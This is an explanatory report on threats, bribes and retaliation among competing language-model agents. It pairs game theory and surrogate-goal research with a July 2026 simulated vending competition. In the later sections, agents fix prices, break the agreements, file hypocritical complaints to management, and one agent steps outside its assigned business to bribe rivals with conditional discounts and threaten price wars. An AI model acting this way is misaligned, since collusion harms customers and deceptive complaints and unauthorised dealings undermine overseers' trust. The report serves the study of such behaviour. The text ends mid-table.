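# Threats and bribes between language-model agents in competitive settings

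## What counts as a threat, a bribe or retaliation between agents

A language-model agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, works through a long series of steps and acts with tools such as email, a payment account or a computer login. Agents competing for the same customers sometimes agree not to fight over them, and one agent then breaks the agreement. The others may respond with threats or bribes. Economists and strategists developed most of the vocabulary for this behavior before such agents existed, to describe firms, trade unions and states.

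Suppose three sellers run drinks machines on the same street. Each pays $1.50 a bottle, and they agree not to charge less than $2.15. Soon afterwards, one of them is charging $2.14. (Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch, gives these figures for a simulation that the testing company Andon Labs ran in July 2026.) A seller still charging $2.15 loses customers over one cent. It can threaten the rival with a deeper cut, pay it to return to $2.15, undercut it without saying anything, report it to whoever has authority over the street, or propose new terms.

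### What makes these moves possible

An agent needs some freedom to act before it can threaten, bribe or retaliate. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, also by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a simulated year. The agent manages stock, orders and prices, negotiates with suppliers, some of them adversarial, pays daily fees and deals with disruptions. The record runs to many millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The agent can quarrel with its suppliers, but it has no competitor to bargain with until the designers add one, as they did in the July 2026 simulation.

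The agents also need a way to send messages. Without one, a seller can punish a rival but not threaten it. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a study of bargaining and deterrence first published in 1960, observed that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the competing agents in the July 2026 simulation could email one another under pseudonyms.

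Payments require money or goods that can change hands. Schelling, following the economist William Fellner, described two firms that divide a market to maximise their combined profit. The division may favour one firm, and the other will accept only if the first can compensate it. If the firms avoid payments because these would be evidence of illegal collusion, they may have to settle for a plan that earns less in total but splits the profit more acceptably. Repeated dealings also matter, because a reprisal or reward usually comes later. A complaint requires an authority that can receive it, tell whether punishment is due, and punish.

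The terms of a bribe or threat also depend on what each side can observe. The price on a machine is public, but the price a rival pays its supplier usually is not. Schelling gives the example of a voter who sells his vote in a secret election. The buyer cannot check the ballot, so he may have to base payment on whether the candidate wins, regardless of how the voter voted. Agents that want to buy or punish conduct they cannot observe may likewise have to base the bargain on something they can.

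### The basic terms

The sentences in this table are illustrations, all from a seller who kept to the $2.15 agreement.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A statement that harm will follow, where the speaker would have reason to act that way in any case | "If you stay at $2.14, I will match you, because I sell nothing at $2.15." |
| Threat | A statement that one will harm another party unless it does as asked | "Go back to $2.15 or I will sell at $1.40 until you are bankrupt." |
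| Promise | A commitment to the other party to do something that it wants | "If you go back to $2.15 tonight, I will stay there all month." |
| Side payment | Money, goods or a discount that one party gives another in return for its conduct | "I will pay you $20 to let me have Tuesday's delivery slot." |
| Bribe | A side payment that buys conduct which harms outsiders or breaks a rule | "I will pay you $20 a week to keep your price at $2.15." |
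| Conditional supply | Selling goods to a rival only on terms that govern how it behaves | "You can have my spare bottles at cost if you sell them for $2.15 or more." |
| Retaliation | Harm done to a party because it defected, announced beforehand or not | "You broke the agreement yesterday, so I cut to $1.90 this morning." |
| Truce | An agreement to stop undercutting or obstructing one another | "Let us both stop cutting prices from today." |

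The $2.15 minimum is a price floor, an agreed price below which no participating seller will sell. Defection means breaking an agreement, or acting against the group's interest, for one's own gain. Collusion is coordination, at others' expense, among parties who are supposed to compete or act independently. The same $20 can therefore be an ordinary side payment or a bribe, depending on what it buys. On this street, almost any payment that helps maintain the price floor is a bribe, because the customers bear the cost.

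Promises and threats depend on each other more than the table suggests. A rival told "go back to $2.15 or I will sell at $1.40" has no reason to comply if it expects the $1.40 price anyway, so the threat must include a promise not to cut the price if the rival complies. Schelling described a game in which a threat fails unless the player making it can also commit to sparing the other side. A promise costs its maker money when it works, because the maker then has to pay, while a threat does so when it fails and has to be carried out. This gives a seller short of cash some reason to try threats before payments.

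Retaliation can be hard to tell from ordinary competition. A seller that responds to a rival's price of $2.14 by charging $2.13 may only be trying to win back customers, in which case it would have cut its price even without an agreement. A price below the $1.50 cost of a bottle suggests retaliation more strongly, and a message naming the broken agreement suggests it more strongly still.

Some broken agreements are lapses rather than defections. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), pairs of agents drew on a shared stock of resources over four rounds. In each round, each agent could send up to five messages before privately choosing what to take. If their combined requests for any resource exceeded the stock, both earned nothing. In 17.1% of 2,880 rounds, an agent went back on a public commitment without saying so. Some agents had evidently seen a better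 option and taken it. Others had lost track of what they proposed, and worked out a new allocation in their private notes without referring to it. Yao and colleagues left it to future work to separate these lapses from calculated betrayal. A partner that sees only the broken commitment cannot tell them apart either, and may punish a lapse as if it were deliberate.

### Schelling's line between a threat and a warning

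Schelling used "threat" more narrowly than the table does, to mean saying that you will do something you would plainly prefer not to do if the moment came. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. By this definition, the seller who will match $2.14 is giving a warning, and the one who talks of selling at $1.40 is making a threat, because that seller would lose ten cents on every bottle.

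A small game in the book shows why this matters. Column moves first and Row responds. If Column takes its favorite option, Row can accept, which gives Column 2 and Row 1, or punish, which gives both of them 0. Row will accept, and Column knows it. Suppose Row announces in advance that it will punish Column unless Column chooses a different option, which is better for Row and gives Column 1. If Column believes the threat, it gives way, because 1 is better than 0. If it doesn't, it takes its 2, and by then Row has nothing to gain from punishing.

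The effect therefore depends entirely on whether Column believes Row, so Row has to give Column a reason to. Row might stake its reputation on following through, hand the decision to somebody with a motive to punish, or put itself in a position where it cannot back down. A threat is credible if its maker would have reason to carry it out if the other party ignored it. Schelling added that if Row commits itself before speaking, its message is in effect a warning, because the incentives it describes already exist.

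Schelling also rejected a common intuition, which he found in the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible only if carrying it out would hurt the other side more than the person making it. People threaten to start price wars, or to bring expensive lawsuits over small damages, and such threats can succeed if the other side believes them, even if the threatener would suffer more. He granted that the comparison matters somewhat when mistakes are possible, because the person making the threat may then have to carry it out and must consider how much that would hurt them.

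An experimenter can write the cost of carrying out a threat into the scenario. *The Strategy of Conflict* gives the payoffs in a matrix. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) includes a story template for generating test threats, in which a caller presses a mayor for a city contract and a blank is left for what it would cost the caller to hire a private investigator to dig up dirt. An open-ended simulation does not specify this cost. Whether a seller would really go down to $1.40 depends on its cash, its stock and what it expects of the coming months, and an outside reader can often only guess at these. Earlier in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling himself used "threat" for a seller who says he will match a price cut, which his later definition makes a warning.

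For these reasons, the wider definition is more practical for reading agents' messages, and Schelling's test can be kept for judging credibility. Yao and colleagues took a similar approach. They had a language model label a round as containing threatening language if an agent used coercive terms to state or imply bad consequences for a partner who did not comply, with the aim of changing what the partner did. Neutral reminders that asking for too much would cancel the round did not count, and neither did firm preferences or plain refusals. Their main example is an agent that demands the stone and says it will otherwise take all of it, so that both earn nothing. This threat would also meet Schelling's test, because carrying it out would ruin the speaker's own round.

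### Whom a threat serves

A threat can help the parties to an agreement whether or not the agreement is good for anyone else. Suppose the boats working a fishery agree on a catch limit, and the other crews threaten to shut out any boat that exceeds it. If the threat works, it protects the fish, the crews' incomes and the supply of fish to consumers. If drinks sellers use the same threat to keep their price at $2.15, their customers pay more.

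Schelling cites an account from 1929 of a garment trade in which the penalty for cutting prices was a bombing, paid for by the price-fixing organisation. This may have been quite effective enforcement. It also illustrates his point that when a state refuses to enforce price agreements, they become harder to keep, but anyone who can enforce them by other means gains power.

Readers can easily confuse whether agents cooperate with whether their cooperation benefits others. In a pricing game, for example, a high "cooperation" score can simply mean that buyers paid more. An agent that breaks an agreed price floor betrays its partners but helps its customers slightly. The betrayal is still evidence of how far others can rely on that agent's word, including in agreements that deserve to last.

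### When a threat can be said to have worked

Three different findings about threats each need their own evidence. The message itself is enough to show that it reads as a threat. Showing that the sender carried out the threat requires a record of the harm and some reason to connect it to the earlier demand. Showing that the threat changed what the recipient did requires knowing what the recipient would have done without it.

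Threats, bribes and retaliation do not form a ranked scale. As Schelling pointed out, a successful threat does not have to be carried out, so most of the executed threats in a record are ones that failed to deter. An effective threat might leave only one email followed by months of quiet, but so might a threat that changed nothing because the rival was about to raise its price anyway.

Yao and colleagues report threatening language in 68 of their 2,880 rounds (2.4%). They counted only public messages, so a plan to coerce that stayed in an agent's private notes would not appear. Automatic and human labels agreed well on threats (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the check covered only 40 rounds, of which two or three contained a threat, depending on which labels are used. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often these agents used threatening words in this game,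 but it doesn't measure whether any partner gave way.

In the same study, Yao and colleagues also ran the game without messages. Where the two agents' goals conflicted most, pairs that could talk earned 63.2% of the best joint reward available, compared with 18.0% for pairs that could not. Talking caused the difference, since the experimenters changed only whether the agents could talk. An equivalent test of threats would compare the recipient's next move in games that were alike except for the threat.

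Theory can work out which threats would be credible, and what it takes for an agreement to last, among parties who calculate correctly, but it can't show whether a given model calculates that way. A long simulation can show what agents do over many months without a scripted conflict, including moves that no experimenter thought to test. But stock, cash, prices and messages all change at once, so it is hard to tell whether any one email caused what happened next. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) cautions that the simulated result from July 2026 does not prove that the model would behave the same way in a live business.

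Observing agents at real work can show that misconduct occurs when real money and customers are at stake, but it gives researchers less control than an experiment. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines, run with six language models, that had taken more than $14,000 in sales and dealt with over 500 people. The company watched for deception, power-seeking, attempts to scam customers and inappropriate emails. Seven machines are too few to show much about how often a rare form of misconduct occurs, and without a comparison machine an observer can seldom tell what a particular message caused.

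## Theory: when threats and payments can hold an agreement together

Three sellers have agreed not to charge less than $2.15 for a bottle that costs them $1.50, and no court will enforce the agreement. Each seller will keep to it only as long as doing so earns more than breaking it. Game theorists study such agreements as repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice day after day and can respond to each other's earlier choices.

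Suppose that customers on the street buy 60 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine, and divide evenly between machines with equal prices. At $2.15, each seller sells 20 bottles and earns 20 × $0.65 = $13 a day. A seller that drops to $2.14, as one agent did in the July 2026 simulation, sells all 60 and earns 60 × $0.64 = $38.40. If the sellers competed for only one day, they would undercut one another until the price reached cost. They would then earn nothing, but they would be in a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing only its own choice.

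### How much the future has to matter

When trading continues, the other sellers can punish a seller tomorrow for breaking the agreement today. The simplest rule is the grim trigger, under which each seller charges $2.15 as long as everyone has done so, and sells at cost forever once anyone has not. The classic source for such rules is Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) summarised his result: players can sustain any outcome that they all prefer to a Nash equilibrium of the one-day game, if they give the future enough weight and return to that equilibrium for good after any deviation.

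That weight is the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of tomorrow's profit relative to today's and includes the chance that the dealings continue. A seller that keeps to the floor expects 13 + 13δ + 13δ² + …, which adds up to 13/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts gets 38.40 today and nothing afterwards. It keeps to the floor if

13/(1 − δ) ≥ 38.40, which means δ ≥ 1 − 13/38.40 ≈ 0.66.

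More generally, let C be the daily profit from complying, D the profit on the day of a defection, and P the daily profit during the punishment. The agreement survives if δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

Undercutting immediately brings in just under three days' profit, so a seller will keep to the agreement only if it expects the agreement to be worth about that much or more. For an agent scored only on its final bank balance, a dollar earned tomorrow counts as much as a dollar earned today, so δ is roughly the chance that the sellers will still be dealing with one another tomorrow. An agent that cannot pay tomorrow's fees has a much lower δ, whatever its instructions about the long run.

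More sellers make the agreement harder to keep, because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to take from the others. With two sellers on the same street, the threshold is 0.49, close to the one half that the textbook chapter *Supergames* derives for its own price-cutting example. With ten, it is 0.90. The level of the price floor hardly changes the threshold. For three sellers, it is 0.655 at a floor of $1.80 and would be 0.664 at $3.00 if customers still bought 60 bottles. The condition can therefore explain why a price agreement lasts, but not why the sellers chose $2.15.

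Sellers rarely fight forever, and a shorter punishment demands more patience:

| Days at cost after an undercut, before prices return to $2.15 | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None is high enough |
| 2 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 0.80 |
| 7 | 0.68 |
| Forever | 0.66 |

In the first row, undercutting earns an extra $25.40 today, and one day of punishment takes away only $13. Once the price has collapsed, all three sellers would gain from making peace immediately, but if they expect to make peace that quickly, the prospect of punishment won't deter any of them from undercutting.

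### Price wars without a cheat

The calculation so far assumes that everyone sees an undercut by the next day. If the others need a week to notice, the undercutter collects $38.40 seven times, and the threshold rises from 0.66 to 0.94.

Sellers sometimes cannot tell whether a rival has cheated. Clarke (1983), drawing on Stigler (1964), points out that what looks like a rival's secret discount may only be an unusual run of data. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, modelled a cartel that polices itself under this uncertainty. Its firms see a market price that moves with both demand and their rivals' output. They cooperate while the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they compete for a fixed period and then cooperate again.

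A simplified version on the street shows the cost. Suppose that on one random day in ten nobody wants a drink, and that sellers can see their own sales but not their rivals' prices. A seller that sells nothing can't tell whether there were no customers or a rival undercut it. The sellers agree that after any day when one of them sells nothing, they will all sell at cost for a few days, then return to $2.15. Let δ be 0.9. If they sell at cost for three days, a seller expects a discounted total of $94.06 from keeping to the floor and $96.27 from undercutting, so the agreement fails. If they do so for four days, the totals are $89.35 and $87.32, so the agreement holds.

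In that version, no seller ever cheats because cheating is unprofitable, but the sellers still spend four days in a price war for every ten days at peace. The wars cost each seller about 24% of what it would earn if the agreement could survive without them. Without the wars, sellers would start cheating again. A price war in a record of agents' dealings therefore does not prove that somebody broke an agreement or that the agreement has collapsed. This is less of a concern for the $2.15 floor than for secret discounts or private deals with suppliers, because prices on vending machines are visible.

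### What payments can and cannot do

Suppose all three sellers have a discount factor of 0.5, because they are short of cash or expect the market to close. Each will keep to the floor only if its daily income x satisfies x/(1 − 0.5) ≥ 38.40, so each needs $19.20 a day. Together they need $57.60 a day, but the street brings in only $39. Payments among the three only redistribute the $39, so no scheme of payments can hold this agreement together.

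Now suppose one seller has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other two have 0.9. The impatient seller still needs $19.20 a day, which is $6.20 more than its share. The patient sellers need only $3.84 each. If each patient seller pays the impatient one $3.10 at closing time, provided it charged $2.15 that day, the impatient seller has just enough reason to comply. Each patient seller keeps $9.90 a day, which has a discounted value of $99, compared with $38.40 from undercutting. The patient sellers also have reason to pay, because withholding $3.10 tonight would end an arrangement whose future is worth $89.10 to each of them.

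Without payments, even the least patient seller has to meet the 0.66 threshold. With payments, the three sellers only have to meet it on average, and their average is (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.77. Payments help because the parties differ, and those who gain a lot from an agreement can compensate one who gains too little.

A seller paid in the morning can take the money and still undercut in the afternoon. To stop the impatient seller from doing this, a payment in advance would have to be $12.40 a day, twice as much as a payment made afterward. Offering a rival money up front for good behavior is therefore expensive, even if the rival tries to calculate correctly.

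Any total payment from $6.20 to $18.32 a day would work, because the patient sellers would still be better off complying if they paid as much as $18.32 between them. The recipient will want the higher figure, and it gains by seeming less patient than it is. A seller with a discount factor of 0.9 could claim to need cash urgently and collect $6.20 a day, even though it would have complied without the payment.

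### Which threats a supplier would carry out

A threat to sell at cost, here $1.50, is credible if the others are expected to do the same. When two machines charge $1.50, the third can sell nothing at a higher price, so it loses nothing by charging $1.50 too. This reasoning doesn't support a threat to sell at $1.40, because a machine would lose money on each sale and could avoid the loss by charging more.

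A threat to cut off a rival's supplies takes more working out. Suppose that one of the three sellers also acts as wholesaler to a rival. It buys bottles at $1.50 and sells them on at $1.70, making 20 cents on each. Its own machine and the third seller's stay at $2.15. If the rival is cut off and its machine stands empty, half of its 20 customers go without a drink, and the other half divide between the two remaining machines. The supplier then earns the following amounts per day:

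| The supplier's choice | Rival cannot buy elsewhere | Rival can buy elsewhere at $1.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply a rival that charges $2.15 | $17.00 | $17.00 |
| Supply a rival that charges $2.14 | $12.00 | $12.00 |
| Cut off a rival that charges $2.14 | $16.25 | $0 |

If the rival has no other source, the threat to cut off its supply is credible. The supplier would lose its $12 wholesale margin on 60 bottles, but it would win back its retail customers and earn $16.25 by selling 25 bottles at a 65-cent margin. Its promise to keep supplying a rival that complies is also credible, because it earns $17 by doing so. The rival earns $9 a day at the floor and nothing when cut off, so it should comply.

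If the rival can buy from another wholesaler, it pays ten cents more per bottle and keeps undercutting. The supplier loses $12 a day and gains nothing. The rival's profit falls from $26.40 to $20.40, which is still more than it would earn at the floor, so the threat would fail even if the supplier carried it out. A supplier might accept this loss to build a reputation with other customers, but it has no reason to if it deals only with this rival.

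Too much power over a rival can also weaken the bargain. Suppose that all 20 of the rival's customers would move to the other two machines. The supplier would then earn $19.50 by cutting the rival off, more than the $17 it earns by supplying a rival that complies. It would have reason to stop deliveries whatever the rival charged, so the rival could not expect complying to protect it.

### Why a known last day causes trouble

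If everyone knows when trading will end, the argument for cooperation can fail by backward induction. On the last day, each seller undercuts because no one can be punished afterwards. On the day before, the sellers know that prices will fall to cost the next day whatever they do, so cooperating earns no reward and they undercut then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier day, back to the first.

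The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The textbook chapter *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that players defect in every round when the number of rounds is fixed. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes that cooperation becomes possible when players cannot anticipate how many times they will play. If an experimenter tells competing agents that a simulation lasts exactly one year and lets them see the date, the agents know which day is the last.

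The most important exception is an uncertain ending. If the market has a 90% chance of opening again each day, no day is certain to be the last, and the sellers can use 0.9 as their discount factor.

Another exception arises if the one-day game has more than one equilibrium. Prices on the street move in whole cents, so all three sellers charging $1.51 is also an equilibrium, because each earns 20 cents a day and would earn nothing by undercutting to $1.50. The sellers can agree to end the year at $1.51 if everyone has kept to the agreement, and at $1.50 otherwise. Over 128 days, 20 cents a day comes to $25.60, slightly more than the $25.40 a seller would gain from a single undercut. In a 365-day year, sellers who did not discount at all could therefore keep the $2.15 floor until day 237. Real sellers are unlikely to organise themselves this way, but the example shows that backward induction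 depends on sellers having no way to reward good conduct at the end.

Uncertainty about rivals can also sustain cooperation. Suppose that 30 days remain and a seller thinks its rivals may be cooperative, meaning that they keep to the price floor until somebody undercuts. If they are, the seller does best by cooperating for 29 days and undercutting on the last, for a total of $415.40. If they are not, it may earn nothing by waiting, when it could have earned up to $38.40 by undercutting today. Waiting is worth the risk if the chance that the rivals are cooperative is at least 9%. Uncooperative rivals then have reason to act as if they were cooperative, at least until the end is near. On this account, cooperation among agents that know the closing date would be most fragile in the final days.

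### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Repeated play can support many agreements, some of them very unequal. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* notes that in most of the equilibria that repetition makes possible, one player earns more than the other. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can impose an unequal split on its own, using a rule based only on the previous round.

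Take the usual payoffs: 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 to a lone defector while the player who cooperated gets 0. One of these extortionate rules works as follows:

- After both players cooperated, cooperate with probability 11/13.
- After cooperating while the other player defected, cooperate with probability 1/2.
- After defecting while the other player cooperated, cooperate with probability 7/26.
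- After both defected, defect.

Over a long game, the extortioner's average score ends up three times as far above 1 as the other player's, whatever the other player does. This multiple, three in this case, is called the extortion factor. If the other player always defects, both players average 1. If it always cooperates, it averages 1.91 and the extortioner averages 3.73, which is more than the extortioner would get from mutual cooperation. A player that cares only about its own score, and treats the extortioner's rule as fixed, should therefore cooperate every time. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* points out that with a factor of one, the rule becomes tit for tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

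An extortioner defects just often enough to take the larger share, and cooperates often enough that the other player still gains by cooperating. It never has to send a threat. On the street, a seller might undercut the price floor every few days, then return to it before the others lose patience.

The weakest assumption is that the extortioner will not change. While the other player defects, the extortioner also earns only 1, so a player that holds out may force a better deal. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* tested people against computer programs in the laboratory. Extortionate programs did better than generous ones when the game was long and the people knew they faced a computer, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. People may have given in because they saw no point in punishing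 a program to change its behavior, or they may simply have learned which move earned them more. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that a prize for finishing ahead makes resistance harder still, which is relevant to any contest that ranks agents against one another.

Extortion has generally done less well in evolutionary models, in which successful strategies spread through a population, at least when the population is large. This is mainly because extortioners do badly against each other. Each insists on three times the other's surplus, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero, so both end up with 1. In a population otherwise made up of players who always cooperate, the extortioners above would do better than the cooperators only until they made up 44% of the population, after which they would meet one another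 too often. Agents that run on the same model and reason in the same way could have this problem from the start.

### The cost of failed threats, and surrogate goals

When a threatener carries out a failed threat, both sides usually lose. Outsiders may gain, as customers do from a price war, but other threats benefit no one. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives the example of a business that threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless a competitor leaves the local market. If the competitor stays and the business runs the ads, the business loses $100 and the competitor's reputation suffers.

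Firmer commitments do not necessarily prevent conflict. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out, committing them to a conflict that neither wanted.

Surrogate goals are a proposal for making failed threats less harmful. Caspar Oesterheld had the idea in 2016 while working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case outcomes from advanced AI, and Tobias Baumann published it in 2017, according to the center's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the example of a person who fears death threats and comes to care just as strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly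 42.82 cm across. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill. The victim may still hand over money, but if the victim refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a harmless metal ball.

In one test story from *Implementing surrogate goals*, a fraudulent company called ScamCo threatens to spread rumors about David, a restaurant owner, unless he buys a directory listing. If the listing costs $50 and the rumors would cost David $200, his agent should pay when it thinks ScamCo is more than 25% likely to follow through. If ScamCo instead threatened to burn its own money, an agent with a surrogate goal would pay in the same cases. ScamCo would be just as likely to get its $50, but if the agent refused and ScamCo carried out the threat, David would lose nothing.

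Baumann wanted adopting a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive as before. If it made threats less profitable, extortionists might punish people for adopting it by harming what they really care about. If it made threats more profitable, there would be more of them. The surrogate goal should also not interfere when nobody is making a threat, and the threatener has to believe that the victim really has it.

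These requirements can conflict. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* points out that observers usually infer what someone values from what that person does. An agent that never uses resources to prevent platinum spheres gives them little reason to think it cares about preventing them. Using some resources for this could convince them but would be wasteful, so Baumann hoped instead for AI systems whose goals others could inspect directly.

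A second difficulty is that the victim does not know how much carrying out each threat would hurt the threatener. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, modelled a threatener that privately knows how much either threat would damage its reputation if carried out. For instance, burning money, the surrogate threat, might look foolish to ScamCo's investors, so ScamCo would go back to threatening to spread rumors. David could make the surrogate threat more attractive by giving in to it more readily, but he would then pay more often.

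A surrogate goal also tempts David to cheat. Once a refused threat no longer harms him, he gains by telling his agent to refuse every threat. ScamCo can foresee this and threaten him with rumors after all. DiGiovanni compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks, and discusses two conditions that might reassure the other side. The first is that an agent makes the same demands as it would if the other side had not taken part in the scheme. The second is that it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the other side would not take part. An agent that demands 60% from everyone, but would have demanded only 50% had it known that no safety scheme would apply, meets the first condition and fails the second. Which condition is needed, and how an agent could prove that it meets either, are open questions.

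*Implementing surrogate goals* tested whether language models can be made to treat a threat to burn money (the surrogate threat) like an ordinary threat. Each of its 101 stories came with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive surrogate threat. Telling the models about the surrogate goal worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The models were first prompted to check whether the story contained a surrogate threat, then to translate it into the ordinary threat, and finally to make a decision, using a prompt that did not mention surrogate goals. Further training on example responses worked about as well as the three-step method. In a separate set of 1,216 situations where money might burn without any threat, the three-step method changed the models' behavior by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, while the simple prompt changed it by more than 10 points when the models answered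 without reasoning first.

The models in these tests included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all long superseded. Some were inclined never to give in, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to write instructions against both tendencies before testing. The tests included no threatener, so they do not show whether an extortionist would switch to the harmless threat.

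Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change to how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off however they would have bargained without the change. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use payments to construct one. Their example is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player can also concede, but would never choose to, because conceding gives the first player 8 and the second 0.

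Before playing, the two players sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve", and the agreement turns their answers into real moves and payments. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays over 3 of the resulting 8. They end with 5 and 3 instead of the 5 and 1 they would have had without the agreement. If both write "dare", a lottery chooses between a real collision and both swerving, with odds that give each player an average of −2. Every payoff under the agreement is 2.5 plus half the original payoff. The strategic problem is therefore unchanged, and each player should write the move they would have made without the agreement, but no outcome is worse for either player and most are better. They can sign without agreeing on who would have backed down.

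The players do have to agree on which improvement to adopt, and different improvements may favor different players. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists this selection problem as one of three reasons an agent might refuse to take part, along with the incentive to make higher demands and the wish to signal aggressiveness. For example, a seller that wants a reputation for ruinous price wars may not want its rivals to know it has agreed to settle them on paper.

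## The Vending-Bench Arena case of July 2026

In July 2026, Andon Labs had three agents, Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), run competing simulated vending machines at the same spot on a busy tourist street in San Francisco. The test, Vending-Bench Arena, is the competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs its machine alone. Each run simulates one year. Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its runs, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

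### What the agents could do to one another

The agents could send email, trade goods and transfer money, according to a summary of a RuntimeWire article by the Japanese technology site TechFeed. They could therefore make threats, side payments and conditional offers of supply without being scripted to do so. Each agent knew that the other operators were AI systems, but human pseudonyms hid which model was which, so it had to judge its rivals by how they behaved during the year rather than by anything it might know about a particular model.

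The agents could also complain to management, which never intervened. Every email to management received the same automatic reply, which TechRepublic quotes from TechCrunch: "Report has been received and may or may not be acted upon." An agent reading this for the first time could reasonably think a complaint might have some effect.

TechRepublic describes the agents' task as making more money than the other models. Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in an earlier run, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance after a year. The July wording may have differed, and the difference between these two goals affects how threats work. A price war that costs each of the three sellers $13 a day hurts an agent trying to maximise its balance, but not one trying only to finish first, because the gaps between the three balances stay the same.

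The same reasoning applies to agreements. A price floor that raises all three balances equally is worthless to an agent that cares only about its rank, unless it plans to break the agreement. The agents' enthusiasm for price floors is therefore consistent with either goal. They may have wanted the extra income, or to hold their rivals' prices at a known level and then undercut them.

### The first price floor

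The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Sol proposed the first agreement and was the first to break it. Drinks cost the agents $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that nobody sell them for less than $2.15, arguing that everyone would profit. Once the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus 5 also cut its price to $2.14. Sol then complained to management about Opus 5 and asked for a fine or disqualification.

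The overnight fall in sales suggests that, at least for water, customers in the simulation bought from the cheapest machine, as the earlier arithmetic assumed. That arithmetic also shows how weak Opus 5's response was. On a street with 60 customers a day, Sol's cut would have earned it an extra $25.40 on the first day, before anyone reacted. If all three machines then charged $2.14, each would make $12.80 a day instead of $13. At a loss of 20 cents a day, Sol would take 127 days to lose its first-day gain.

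If Kimi K3 stayed at $2.15, Sol would do even better. Sol and Opus 5 would share the customers and each make $19.20 a day, more than either earned under the agreement. Kimi K3, the only seller that had kept the agreement, would sell nothing and bear the entire penalty for Sol's breach.

Matching the price was probably the right move for Opus 5 that morning, since it was selling no water at $2.15. But it would have been the right move even without an agreement, so it is hard to call it retaliation. To deter Sol from breaking the agreement again, Opus 5 would have had to make the breach unprofitable. On the simplified street, this takes at least two days of Opus 5 and the other machines all selling at cost.

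Sol had a financial reason to complain, even though it was asking an authority to enforce a price-fixing agreement and anyone who compared the two machines' price histories could see who had cut first. If management had disqualified Opus 5, the two remaining sellers on the simplified street would each have had 30 customers instead of 20, worth another $6.40 a day at a price of $2.14. Over the remaining 300 days, that is $1,920 each, so even a 1% chance that management would act was worth about $19 to Sol. Sending an email takes an agent almost no effort, so every competitor has a reason to complain if nobody checks who is at fault or penalises false or hypocritical complaints.

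### Discounts with conditions attached

Opus 5 later moved into wholesaling, which was outside the business it had been assigned. According to Inc. Russia, it offered rivals discounts on stock only if they kept to retail prices that suited Opus 5, and it threatened a price war against those that refused. In this report's terms, the offer was conditional supply. Where it kept retail prices up, the discount was also a bribe, because customers paid for it through those prices.

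Supplying its rivals gave Opus 5 two advantages. It could see whether they complied, because the condition concerned a price displayed on a machine. It also learned what the rivals had paid for their stock, which competitors usually keep private.

The weakness of such an offer is that the rival receives the discount before it has done what the discount pays for. It can take the cheap bottles and use them to undercut the supplier. Suppose that a rival on the simplified street can always buy bottles at $1.50, and that Opus 5 buys in bulk and offers them for ten cents less as long as the rival charges $2.15. If the rival undercuts, the discount ends and all three sell at cost from then on. The discount factor the rival needs in order to comply depends heavily on how Opus 5 delivers the ten cents:

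| How the rival receives the ten cents | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| No discount | 0.661 |
| On as many bottles as it wants, in advance | 0.662 |
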